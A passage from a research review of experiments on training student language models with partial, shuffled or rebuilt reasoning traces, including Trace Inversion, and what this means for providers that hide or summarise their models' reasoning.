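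In another test, an untrained model rewrote one part of the trace. This changed the perplexity of the original answer very little. Perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for a model to predict, was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with a new middle, 1.56 with a new beginning and 1.58 with a new end.

All three tests concern a model that reads a finished trace and writes an answer from it. The result usually appears near the end of the trace, where the model can copy it. Hwang and colleagues could delete even the middle 75% of a finished trace, just before the model answered, without changing the average score by more than 0.05 points. This doesn't show that a student could learn to do the reasoning from the remaining text. As Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, language models also tend to neglect the middle of any long text, even when it contains something important.

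Much of the reasoning happens in the middle. Hwang and colleagues had three language models label sample steps from long s1K traces, and 54% of the steps in the middle were deductions, compared with 44% at the beginning and 31% at the end. The middle also had slightly more backtracking than the end, and far more than the beginning. The students may have managed without the middle because the beginning and end also contain many deductions.

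A student's existing ability also seems to matter. With s1K, dropping the middle helped only students that already scored above roughly 60–65% on tests of general knowledge. With the much larger OpenThoughts3, weaker students benefited too. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a capable student can fill in the missing steps. If so, an excerpt protects a provider least against competitors who start from a strong model.

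Hwang and colleagues also tested rewritten traces, which are especially relevant to current practice because providers that hide traces mostly show rewritten text instead of cuts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite the s1K traces, ten steps at a time, at about half the length while keeping every essential step. After training on the result, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 60.1%, and its AIME score was 33.3% instead of 64.4%. By the same approximate calculation as before, Claude's version gave about a third of the gain from full traces. With rewrites from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 49.6%, below the untrained score. The rewrites were meant to keep more of the content than the cuts did, but they were much worse to learn from. Hwang and colleagues suspect that rewriting disturbs the wording and structure of the reasoning.

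### The first half without the answer

In both of these studies, the student still saw how each example ended. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) removed the ending by joining the question, trace and answer into one text and keeping only the first half of its tokens. The experiments covered five collections of traces, three pairs of models and two tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each problem. On average, students trained on the shortened texts scored 91% as high as students trained on the complete texts, with results ranging from 75% to 99%.

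The 91% is not a retained gain, because it leaves out what the student could do before training. If $s$ is the student's score as a share of the full-trace score, and $u$ is its untrained score as a share of the same, then

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{s - u}{1 - u}$$

If a student reaches 91% of the full-trace score ($s = 0.91$), the retained gain is 91% if the untrained student solved nothing, 82% if it already reached half of the full-trace score, and 55% if it reached four-fifths. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the untrained student scored 82.6% on MATH500 and the fully trained one 90.2%, so a student that learned nothing would still reach 92% of the full score. Chen and colleagues plot their untrained scores but do not list them, so the retained gain can't be calculated exactly for their experiment.

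The 91% also depends on more than text. Chen and colleagues trained their students on a mixture of two measures of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + (1 - \lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$ is the error used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$ compares the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues mostly used $\lambda = 0.5$, but for one pair of models and one collection they also tried $\lambda = 0$, which uses the text alone. With the mixture, a student trained on half of the text reached 86% of the score it got from the full text on AIME 2024 and 88% on AIME 2025. With the text alone, it reached 74% on AIME 2024 (13.4% of problems solved against 18.2%) and 80% on AIME 2025 (16.0% against 20.0%).

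An outsider can't get such probabilities from the companies that hide their traces, but could run an open model over the excerpts and use its probabilities instead. An outsider could therefore achieve the higher figures too, since the stronger models in this experiment were openly available Qwen3 models that hadn't written the traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four of the five collections, and another Qwen model wrote the fifth.

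Chen and colleagues also trained students on the second half of each text, and these students did much worse. This comparison is less fair than Jia and colleagues' comparison of heads and tails because each text includes the question. The second half therefore usually starts in the middle of a solution to a problem the student never sees.

Size mattered here too. Students with 4 or 8 billion parameters improved steadily as they saw more of each text, but those with 0.6 or 1.7 billion barely improved on their untrained scores however much they saw.

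### When part of a trace is worse than none

A partial trace can also harm the student. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records. The teacher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each training example showed the current page, the teacher's visible reasoning about it and the action the teacher took, such as a click. The reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters per example. Lù and Reddy tried cutting it short or removing it, and tested the student on 381 new tasks.

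| Reasoning in the training examples | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 31.0% |
| Full | 41.5% |
| None, actions only | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

Cutting the reasoning to 500 characters erased the whole gain, and cutting it to 250 left the student worse than before training. The difference between 500 characters and no reasoning is only about ten tasks, which could be chance. With 250 characters, the student solved about 26 fewer tasks than with no reasoning, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

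Lù and Reddy also trained students on fewer recorded tasks with the reasoning intact. The student completed 32.0% of the test tasks when trained on 285 recordings and 37.0% when trained on 715. The student trained on 2,322 recordings without the reasoning scored between these two. Removing the reasoning therefore lowered the score about as much as removing 70–90% of the recordings.

A student may learn less when a commercial model does more of its reasoning out of view. Lù and Reddy collected a second set of recordings with a higher thinking budget for Gemini, the teacher. The visible reasoning did not get longer, and the student trained on it completed only 24.4% of the tasks. They guess that Gemini deliberated more internally and wrote a more condensed version for the reader, but they did not test this. The teacher succeeded somewhat less often with the higher budget. However, Lù and Reddy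 trained the student only on recordings that an automatic judge had marked as successful, and the number of examples was similar, so the teacher's failures are unlikely to explain much of the 17-point difference.

Muennighoff and colleagues found a large loss in mathematics when training examples were cut short. Training software cuts off any part of an example beyond a maximum length. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K with a shorter maximum, it scored 30% on AIME 2024 instead of 50%. The model scored 26.7% before training, so it made only about 14% of the gain it made with the longer maximum. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, the loss amounts to six problems, and chance could account for a good part of it.

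### Why some cuts do so much more damage

The four experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | What the cut removed | Was the answer still there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, head, MATH500 | Second half of the trace | Yes | 92% of the gain |
| Chen and colleagues, first half, AIME | Second half of the whole text | No | 91% of the score |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, shorter maximum, AIME | Ends of long examples | Not in examples that lost their ending | 14% of the gain |
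| Lù and Reddy, 500 characters, websites | End of each long block of reasoning | Yes, as the action | 0% of the gain |

The kind of task may partly explain why the results differ, since the web agents did badly and most maths students did well. It can't be the whole explanation, because AIME appears among both the good and the bad results.

There is slightly more evidence that partial traces work less well for harder problems. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, training on only the head of each trace kept 92% of the gain on MATH500 but 69% on the harder AIME. When Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on only the beginnings of OpenThoughts3 traces, it lost 10 points on AIME and 0.2 on MATH500. A hard problem may need more exploration before the right idea turns up, and a student that sees only the opening would miss that idea. But the same cut raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AIME score by 2.2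 points. Jia and colleagues also divided MATH500 into five levels of difficulty, and on the hardest level the student trained on both ends of each trace beat the one trained on full traces. MATH500 is also a weak comparison because the students could already solve most of it and had little left to gain.

Lù and Reddy suggest that broken endings hurt their student by teaching it to write reasoning that stops in the middle of a thought. Chen and colleagues' texts also broke off at an arbitrary token, but their students did well. The difference may be due to what followed the break. In Lù and Reddy's web-agent examples, an action followed the unfinished thought, so the student may have learned to stop thinking early and act. In Chen and colleagues' examples, nothing followed, so their students had no early stop to imitate.

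Jia and colleagues' heads fall in between. The answer followed a half-finished trace, but the trace was cut at the end of a step instead of mid-sentence. Their student did not learn to stop early, and wrote about as much on MATH500 as the student trained on full traces (3,178 tokens against 3,214). This suggests that cutting at the end of a step does less harm than cutting mid-sentence. None of the researchers tested this directly by cutting the same traces both ways.

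Whether students saw the answer doesn't distinguish the good results from the bad either. The web agents always saw the correct action and still did badly, while Chen and colleagues' students did well without the answer section. However, a trace often states the result long before it ends. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 find the first correct derivation of the answer in 100 examples from each collection. If students did well because the first half contained the result, their performance should have dropped most where the result came late.

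| Collection | Average position of the first correct derivation | Share of full score kept with the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-1 | 41% of the way through | 90% |
| Bespoke | 42% | 91% |
| OpenThoughts | 43% | 97% |
| SkyT1 | 54% | 84% |
| Nemotron | 56% | 93% |

SkyT1 fits the prediction, but Nemotron doesn't. Its answers came latest, yet its students kept more of the full score than students trained on two of the collections with early answers. Five collections are too few to rule out an effect, but there is no sign of a strong one.

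A missing ending may still matter because a student that rarely sees an example reach its answer has little chance to learn when to stop reasoning and give one. This could explain the loss in Muennighoff and colleagues' test, which used only 1,000 training examples. Chen and colleagues used 8,000 to 40,000 examples from each collection, and kept only those under 4,000 tokens when complete. The amount of data and the length of the traces are therefore also possible explanations, and the experiments don't separate them.

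### Shorter excerpts and more questions

R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' sample, so half of an average trace would be roughly five times as long as GPT-5.4 mini's typical summary. Results for half-traces may therefore overstate what an outsider could do with the few lines a provider might be willing to show.

Chen and colleagues tested shares of the trace from 10% to 100% at 10-point intervals. Scores rose with the share and then flattened. Using a standard method for finding the bend in a curve, they located it between 20% and 60%, depending on the models, the data and the test. In some settings, the first fifth of the text therefore gave the student most of the benefit. Jia and colleagues also found that scores generally rose with the share of steps they kept.

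An outsider can also make up for short excerpts by asking more questions. Jia and colleagues compared a random half of each of the 93,000 OpenR1Math traces with full traces from two smaller collections, s1K (about 1,000 examples) and LIMO (about 800). The student scored 88.0% on MATH500 with the halves, 83.6% with s1K and 80.0% with LIMO. The collections differ in their questions as well as their size, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test quantity against completeness. Still, the results suggest that a provider that shortens its traces but lets one customer collect tens of thousands may reveal more than one that shows a few hundred in full.

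## Does it matter which steps are missing or out of order?

Jia and colleagues trained students on a random half of each trace's steps. This worked nearly as well as training on full traces on one collection, but far worse than no training on another. One hypothesis that may help explain this is that students mainly learn the structure of reasoning (when to try an approach, check it or turn back) and learn much less from the facts in each step.

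A longer trace for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 might read: "Add them one at a time: 1, 3, 6, 10. This will take too long. Pair the first with the last instead: 1 + 100 = 101, and there are 50 pairs. Check on 1 to 4: two pairs of 5 make 10, which is right." If someone changes 101 to 107, a reader can still see the model drop a slow method, find a better one and test it. If someone deletes the first two sentences, everything left is true, but "instead" no longer refers to anything. The hypothesis predicts that missing steps like these would harm a student's learning more than wrong numbers would.

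### Damaged facts and damaged order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly compared the effects of removing and reordering steps. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, as the teacher and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student. The training set had 4,618 maths problems that the teacher had answered correctly, each with a long trace followed by a worked solution. Another model split the traces into steps, starting a new one wherever the trace turned back, checked itself or otherwise changed direction. They then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the worked solution unchanged. In separate versions, they kept the steps in place but damaged their content.

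The student averaged 54.2% on four maths tests before training and 66.3% after training on the undamaged traces. (The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained student, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%.)

| Change to the traces | Share changed | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | All examples | 63.1 |
| Reflection words such as "wait" removed | 20 / 50 / 100% | 62.3 / 65.9 / 63.0 |
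| Digits replaced at random | 20 / 50 / 70 / 100% | 64.5 / 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 33 / 67 / 100% | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33 / 67 / 100% | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
| Steps replaced from other problems | 33 / 67 / 100% | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

Shuffling every step removed about 84% of the gain, though all the original text was still there. Deleting every step, which left only the worked solution, put the student almost five points below its starting level. Its AIME responses shrank to about 620 tokens, compared with about 13,000 after training on full traces.

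Shorter responses can't explain the damage from shuffling, because the student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote even more on AIME, about 18,000 tokens. But its reasoning was incoherent. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without having written a first case.

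The contrast was less sharp when the researchers changed only a third of the steps. Average scores were then 62.3% to 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers or missing reflection words. Half of the average comes from AIME and AMC, two competitions with 30 and 40 problems, so chance can move it by nearly three points. The experiment therefore shows that heavy damage to the order of steps is very harmful, but not that a few missing steps are worse than a few wrong facts.

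The sudden collapse when all digits are random also needs explaining. With 70% of digits replaced, each by a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

and each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. A student that can work out the likeliest digit will still write the correct one. With all digits replaced, every digit has probability 0.1 and there is nothing left to learn. Random errors in content may thus partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Shuffling does not cancel out in the same way. Because most steps begin with a change of direction, most shuffled traces open with one, and the student learns to open that way too.

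### Later tests of the hypothesis

Other researchers have confirmed that students can learn from traces with wrong answers. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that such traces alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 43.8%. However, a wrong answer doesn't mean most of the reasoning is wrong. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues examined ten wrong-answer solutions from one of Google's Gemma models and found only minor problems in six. They also found that four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

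Chandra and colleagues then had the same model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the training set of a smaller Gemma model. The student scored 12% on MATH500 before training. After training, it scored 23% with none of these solutions in the set, 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half and 8% when they made up all of it. These were short solutions rather than long traces, but the results suggest that content matters once enough of it is wrong.

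Missing content can do similar damage. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes student models trained on short traces from which an automatic method had deleted about half the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.3% on maths when the method could delete anything, and 60.8% when it had to keep the mathematical tokens.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, tried to transfer the structure of a teacher model's reasoning without using the teacher's text. They labelled the steps in reasoning models' traces as routine work, deep reasoning, self-checking or exploration, and counted how often each kind followed another. A model with no special reasoning training then wrote new traces with the same pattern of transitions. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 25.3% on six maths tests before training.

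| Training traces (20,000) | Average score | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by gpt-oss-120b | 39.3% | 7.7% |
| Written by an ordinary model | 27.8% | 1.0% |
| Written by an ordinary model in gpt-oss's pattern | 32.4% | 1.0% |

The borrowed pattern raised the retained gain from 18% to 51%, which is good evidence that the shape of the reasoning matters. But the benefit came from the easier tests. On AIME 2025 the student did no better than before training, so the pattern did not make up for whatever else the real traces contained.

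One result in the same paper fits the hypothesis less well. The patterns of gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 were almost identical by this measure, with a correlation as high as 0.95. Yet a base version of the Llama student averaged 33.7% after training on gpt-oss's traces and 19.5% after training on R1's. Chen, Du and colleagues conclude that small changes in shape can have large effects. Their measure may also miss something important.

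Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a similar gap on a larger scale and looked for the cause. They collected traces with correct answers from gpt-oss-120b and a newer version of R1 for the same 500,000 or so maths problems. All four student models did better when trained on gpt-oss's traces, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. R1's traces often jumped to a new idea without following the last one far, while gpt-oss's took their deductions further. Removing the R1 traces with the most frequent branching raised the students' scores by an average of 3.6 points on five tests. A student can therefore learn to turn back too often as well as too rarely.

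The researchers also deleted random steps from both sets of traces. Students trained on the gpt-oss traces did much worse, but those trained on the R1 traces did only slightly worse and sometimes improved. This limits the earlier finding, because the harm from missing steps evidently depends on how much of the teacher's trace was redundant. It may also explain why random steps worked well with Jia and colleagues' collection of R1 traces but failed with their collection from several models. But the two groups used different versions of R1, and nobody has tested this explanation.

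Some students don't even need steps from the right problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. They then swapped the traces, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the trace from a different maze. The student solved 10.0% of new mazes after training without traces, 79.9% with the right traces and 83.3% with the swapped ones. Because the swapped steps were about the wrong maze, the student can't have learned its method from them.

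This seems to be the opposite of what Li and colleagues found when they inserted steps from other problems. One difference is that a swapped trace keeps a consistent order throughout, while inserted steps break the order many times. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but that accuracy recovered as the share grew. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Mazes are very different from competition maths, though Valmeekam and colleagues' tests with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B gave broadly similar results.

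### How a student can finish a trace itself

If a break in the reasoning is what harms a student, one remedy is to have the student write the missing part. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, did this with the openings of DeepSeek-R1's traces:

1. Split the teacher's trace into sentences, and show the student the question and the first half of them.
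2. Ask the student whether this opening already contains the essential steps. If it does, try a shorter opening, and if not, try a longer one.
3. Repeat until the shortest sufficient opening is found, then have the student continue from there to an answer.
4. Discard the example if the answer is wrong. Otherwise, train the student on the teacher's opening joined to its own continuation.

In one trace of 48 sentences, the student judged that the first 24 were enough, as were the first 12, but that the first 6, 9, 10 and 11 were not, so the trace was cut after the twelfth. Halving the range each time took an average of 7.4 questions per trace, compared with about 140 when the researchers checked one sentence at a time.

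Another problem was to find the remainder when 9 × 99 × 999 × …, up to a number with 999 nines, is divided by 1,000. On its own, the student answered 999. The teacher's opening already contained most of the solution, having worked out the remainders after division by 8 and 125, and from there the student reached the correct answer, 109.

Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 problems and tested the students on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500. The table gives average scores.

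| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| Teacher's full trace | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's opening only | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| Student's continuation only | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| Opening and continuation | 39.6% | 51.1% |

Both students did better with the joined version than with the full trace or either part alone, but the margins are small. Almost all of Qwen2.5's advantage over full traces comes from two extra correct answers on each of the AIME tests. The method also beat full traces with a smaller Llama model and a larger Qwen model, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

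An outsider who sees only the opening of each trace could use the same method, but couldn't choose where the trace is cut. Liu and colleagues had the full traces and could cut each one where it suited the student, on average after about 4,500 of 9,300 tokens. A provider could cut much earlier, and the student would then fail to finish many of the hard problems, so those examples would drop out of the training set. When the researchers used openings of fixed length instead, AIME scores generally rose with longer openings, while MATH500 scores fell.

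### One long excerpt or scattered steps

These results suggest why students could do without the middle of a trace. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and a student sees the first 25 and the last 25. Those 50 steps form 49 consecutive pairs, 48 of which were also consecutive in the teacher's trace. If the student instead sees a random 50 steps in their original order, on average only about half of the 49 pairs were consecutive in the teacher's trace. In general, when $k$ of $n$ steps are kept at random, the expected share of such pairs is $k/n$. Shuffling all 100 steps preserves, on average, about one of the original 99 pairs.

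The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. In experiments by Jia and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, students trained on both ends of a trace generally did better than students trained on random steps. But keeping both ends also guarantees that the student sees the problem's set-up and final result, which may explain the advantage instead. Intact order isn't enough by itself, since some students did badly with only the end of each trace, and Lù and Reddy's web agents did badly with only the beginning of each block of reasoning. The number of intact joins between steps doesn't predict Li and colleagues' scores well either. Shuffling all the steps destroys more joins than deleting two-thirds of them, yet students trained on the shuffled traces scored slightly higher.

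None of these researchers compared two ways of keeping half of each trace, as alternate single steps and as alternate blocks of ten steps. That would be a direct test, because both versions would cover the whole trace evenly and differ mainly in the number of breaks.

If the explanation is right, a provider helps others copy its model's reasoning more by showing one long excerpt than by showing the same number of scattered steps, and most by showing an excerpt from the opening. Liu and colleagues' student model learned much less when given the middle or last third of a trace to continue from than when given the first third. Scattered steps would have to be sparse to offer much protection, since removing a third of the steps did only modest harm in Li and colleagues' experiment. The protection would also vary by model, and a provider whose model writes like R1 could remove many steps with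 almost no effect on a student.

Withholding a few key steps may not prevent copying, because the key steps are hard to identify. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) reports that a model could still answer correctly when its trace omitted the 80% of steps where its next words had been most predictable. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that choosing steps by predictability was no better than choosing them at random, and that the useful information was spread over the whole trace. Both results come from models reading a trace, not from student models trained on one.

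A model that reads disordered steps, rather than training on them, can still find the solution to a particular problem. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of gpt-oss-120b's traces and had the model answer immediately. Its accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.9% on AIME 2025, but by about seven points on programming problems. Scattering or shuffling the steps may therefore make the capability harder to copy but still reveal the solution.

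An outsider could also try to restore the missing or misordered steps. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a training stage in which a student model learns to reconstruct a trace whose steps have been shuffled and often partly blanked out. This training requires complete traces, but an outsider could get those from an open model and then use the trained student on a provider's fragments.

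## Can a usable trace be rebuilt from a summary or a final answer?

Only someone who has some of the steps can restore the missing ones. Customers of most commercial reasoning models see only an answer and perhaps a summary, so an outsider who wants a full trace must have another model write one. For example, that model might be given a question asking for the sum of 1 to 100, the answer 5050 and the summary "pair the numbers and count the pairs". It might then write a page of working that includes a false start and ends with a check.

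A rebuilt trace can be useful without resembling the hidden one. But if a student model improves after training on it, the improvement may come from the provider's fragments, which are the only part the provider can control, or from the ability of the model that rebuilt the trace.

### How Trace Inversion works

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to work backwards from a question and answer to a trace, a method they call Trace Inversion. The general idea appeared earlier in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), which describes searching for the thinking that best explains a good piece of human writing by starting with a rough guess and revising it.

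An inversion model has to learn from examples with known traces, which the teacher does not provide, so the researchers got them from a surrogate. For each question $x'$, the surrogate produced a trace $t'$ and an answer $y'$, and another model condensed the trace into a summary $b'$. The inversion model $I$ then learned to predict the trace from everything else, by lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log p_I(t' \mid x', y', b')$$

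averaged over the examples. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but there the model sees only the question and has to predict the answer as well as the trace. A second version leaves out $b'$, for providers that show only answers.

Once trained, the inversion model takes the teacher's answers and summaries and writes a trace to fit each one. The student then trains on the rebuilt trace followed by the teacher's answer. Because the inversion model was trained only on the surrogate's traces, the method depends on the assumption that the teacher's answers and summaries relate to good reasoning in much the same way as the surrogate's do.

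Zhang and colleagues tried two surrogates, R1 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The distilled model is much weaker than the teachers, scoring 32.6% on JEEBench compared with 87.1% for R1 and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. The inversion model started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also one of the two students.

### How close the rebuilt traces came to R1's

The researchers compared the rebuilt traces with R1's real ones, which averaged about 6,130 tokens.

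| What wrote the trace | Tokens, from summary and answer | F1 | Tokens, from answer only | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with instructions but no training | 979 | 0.35 | 1,040 | 0.38 |
| Inversion model, weak surrogate | 4,972 | 0.53 | 5,434 | 0.49 |
| Inversion model, R1 as surrogate | 5,767 | 0.64 | 6,021 | 0.57 |

(The paper's text gives 0.58 for the highest F1 score, where its table has 0.64.)

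A model that only follows instructions writes something closer to a long summary than to a trace. Training corrects the length and raises the overlap, but the fragments contribute little to this improvement. With the weak surrogate, adding the summary raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.53. Using R1 instead of the weak surrogate, without a summary, gave 0.57. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from R1's general writing style, which an inversion model can learn from any of R1's traces, and from words that any solution to the same problem would contain.

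Longer matches were also rarer. When the surrogate was weak, the score for shared pairs of neighbouring words was about 0.30 with the summary and 0.22 without it. So Trace Inversion produces text of about the right length, in a similar style and on the same problem, but it doesn't recover what R1 wrote.

### What students learned from traces rebuilt from R1's outputs

The students did better than might be expected from these overlap scores. All the rebuilt traces in this table come from the inversion model with the weak surrogate, the more realistic case because it had no access to R1's traces. Scores are percentages.

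| Training material | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 28.3 | 16.6 | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| R1's answers | 21.6 | 17.2 | 61.0 | 44.0 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0 | 18.2 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 19.7 | 11.3 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 29.7 | 16.3 | 66.4 | 44.8 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 36.3 | 24.2 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
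| R1's full traces | 43.7 | 23.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 |

Qwen's scores on JEEBench are the clearest case, because that is where full traces helped Qwen most relative to chance variation. Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers gave it 52% of the gain from full traces, while those rebuilt from answers alone gave it about 9%. That 9% is only 1.4 points, which could easily be luck on a test of about 500 problems.

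After training directly on the same summaries and answers, Qwen scored 24.0%, more than four points below its untrained score. The provider's text was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the form of the training data. This is a practical example of usable information, since Qwen could learn from the reconstruction but not from the fragments themselves.

An outsider with only a weak surrogate got a good deal from R1's summaries but almost nothing from its answers. Adding the summaries to the reconstruction raised all four scores by 5.4 to 7.9 points. Without them, the rebuilt traces left the students within five points of their starting scores, sometimes above and sometimes below. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar contrast in students that went through reinforcement learning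 afterwards.

These summaries were probably easier to invert than a provider's would be. R1 doesn't summarise its own reasoning, so the researchers had a small model condense its traces, much as they had done with the surrogate's. The inversion model was therefore given the same kind of summary it had been trained on.

An outsider could train on the surrogate's own traces without using the teacher at all, so it matters how much better the rebuilt traces are. On JEEBench, Qwen scored 16.6 points higher with the rebuilt traces than with the surrogate's. About half of that difference arose because the surrogate's traces made Qwen worse, and the rebuilt traces improved on the untrained model by 8.0 points. For Llama on MATH500, the rebuilt traces were only 1.4 points better than the surrogate's.

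Wrong answers may also have made the surrogate's traces worse for training. Zhang and colleagues don't describe removing them, and a model that solves a third of JEEBench will get many hard training questions wrong. The rebuilt traces came with R1's answers, which were usually right. To separate the value of R1's reasoning from that of correct answers, the researchers would also have needed to train a student on only the surrogate traces with correct answers.

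### Results with a commercial teacher

GPT-5.4 mini's traces are hidden, so its retained gain can't be calculated. The available comparisons are with the untrained students and with each surrogate's own traces.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
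| GPT's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |

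Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before training, 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, and 52.4% after training on rebuilt traces. The researchers highlight the 36-point gap between the last two scores, but most of it comes from the drop caused by training on the summaries. Training on R1's traces, which anyone can collect because the model is openly available, raised Llama to 59.6% without any help from GPT-5.4 mini.

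Across the six columns, traces rebuilt with R1 as the surrogate did better than R1's own traces twice, equally well once and worse three times. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so using GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher could add little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect inversion to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any surrogate. That case should also concern a provider most, because a company's best model is the one without an open equivalent.

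The weak surrogate comes closer to that case, because GPT-5.4 mini was far stronger than the surrogate. The rebuilt traces beat the surrogate's own in five of the six columns, so the fragments evidently contributed something. But the gains over the untrained students were modest. Qwen improved by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and Llama by 6.2 and 0.2. The surrogate scored 81.4% on MATH500, 32.6% on JEEBench and 27.6% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen scored lower on all three even after training on the rebuilt traces, so an outsider would have done better to keep using the surrogate.

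Training on more questions improved Qwen's scores. With R1 as the surrogate, its JEEBench score rose from 38.8% with 5,000 of GPT's answers to 43.7% with 10,000 and 44.5% with 15,000. Its MATH500 score was 67.0% with 5,000 answers, which is below the untrained model's, then 76.0% (77.6% in the paper's text) and 80.8%. At the prices of the time, 10,000 answers with summaries cost $173. Some public collections contain more than a million examples, so larger gains are plausible, but the JEEBench score was already levelling off at about half of GPT-5.4 mini's own. The researchers did not run the same test with growing numbers of R1's own traces, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was due to GPT's outputs.

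Coding hardly improved in any of these experiments. The best result came with R1 as both teacher and surrogate, when Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.9% to 32.2%. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, neither student beat its untrained score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rebuilt traces apply a mathematical style of reasoning to programming problems. In one test, they removed the traces from the coding examples and kept only the answers. Llama's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, so the rebuilt traces had been lowering its score there. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the same change reduced Llama's score from 10.0% to 5.3%.

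### How a reconstruction can teach better than the original

When R1 served as both teacher and surrogate, traces rebuilt from its answers alone sometimes gave better results than its real ones. On MATH500, Qwen scored 74.1% with the rebuilt traces and 72.2% with the real ones, while Llama scored 62.0% and 59.6%. These differences are about as large as chance variation, and on JEEBench Qwen did far worse with the rebuilt traces (33.2% instead of 43.7%). There are still good reasons why rebuilt traces could work better than real ones.

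One is that a model that knows the answer can leave out dead ends. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a proof that $x^2 + y^2 < 1$ for positive numbers with $x^3 + y^3 = x - y$. The excerpt from R1's trace tries a convexity argument, then a substitution, then a rearrangement, and abandons each. The rebuilt trace sets $t = y/x$, which must be less than 1, and finds

$$x^2 + y^2 = \frac{(1 - t)(1 + t^2)}{1 + t^3}$$

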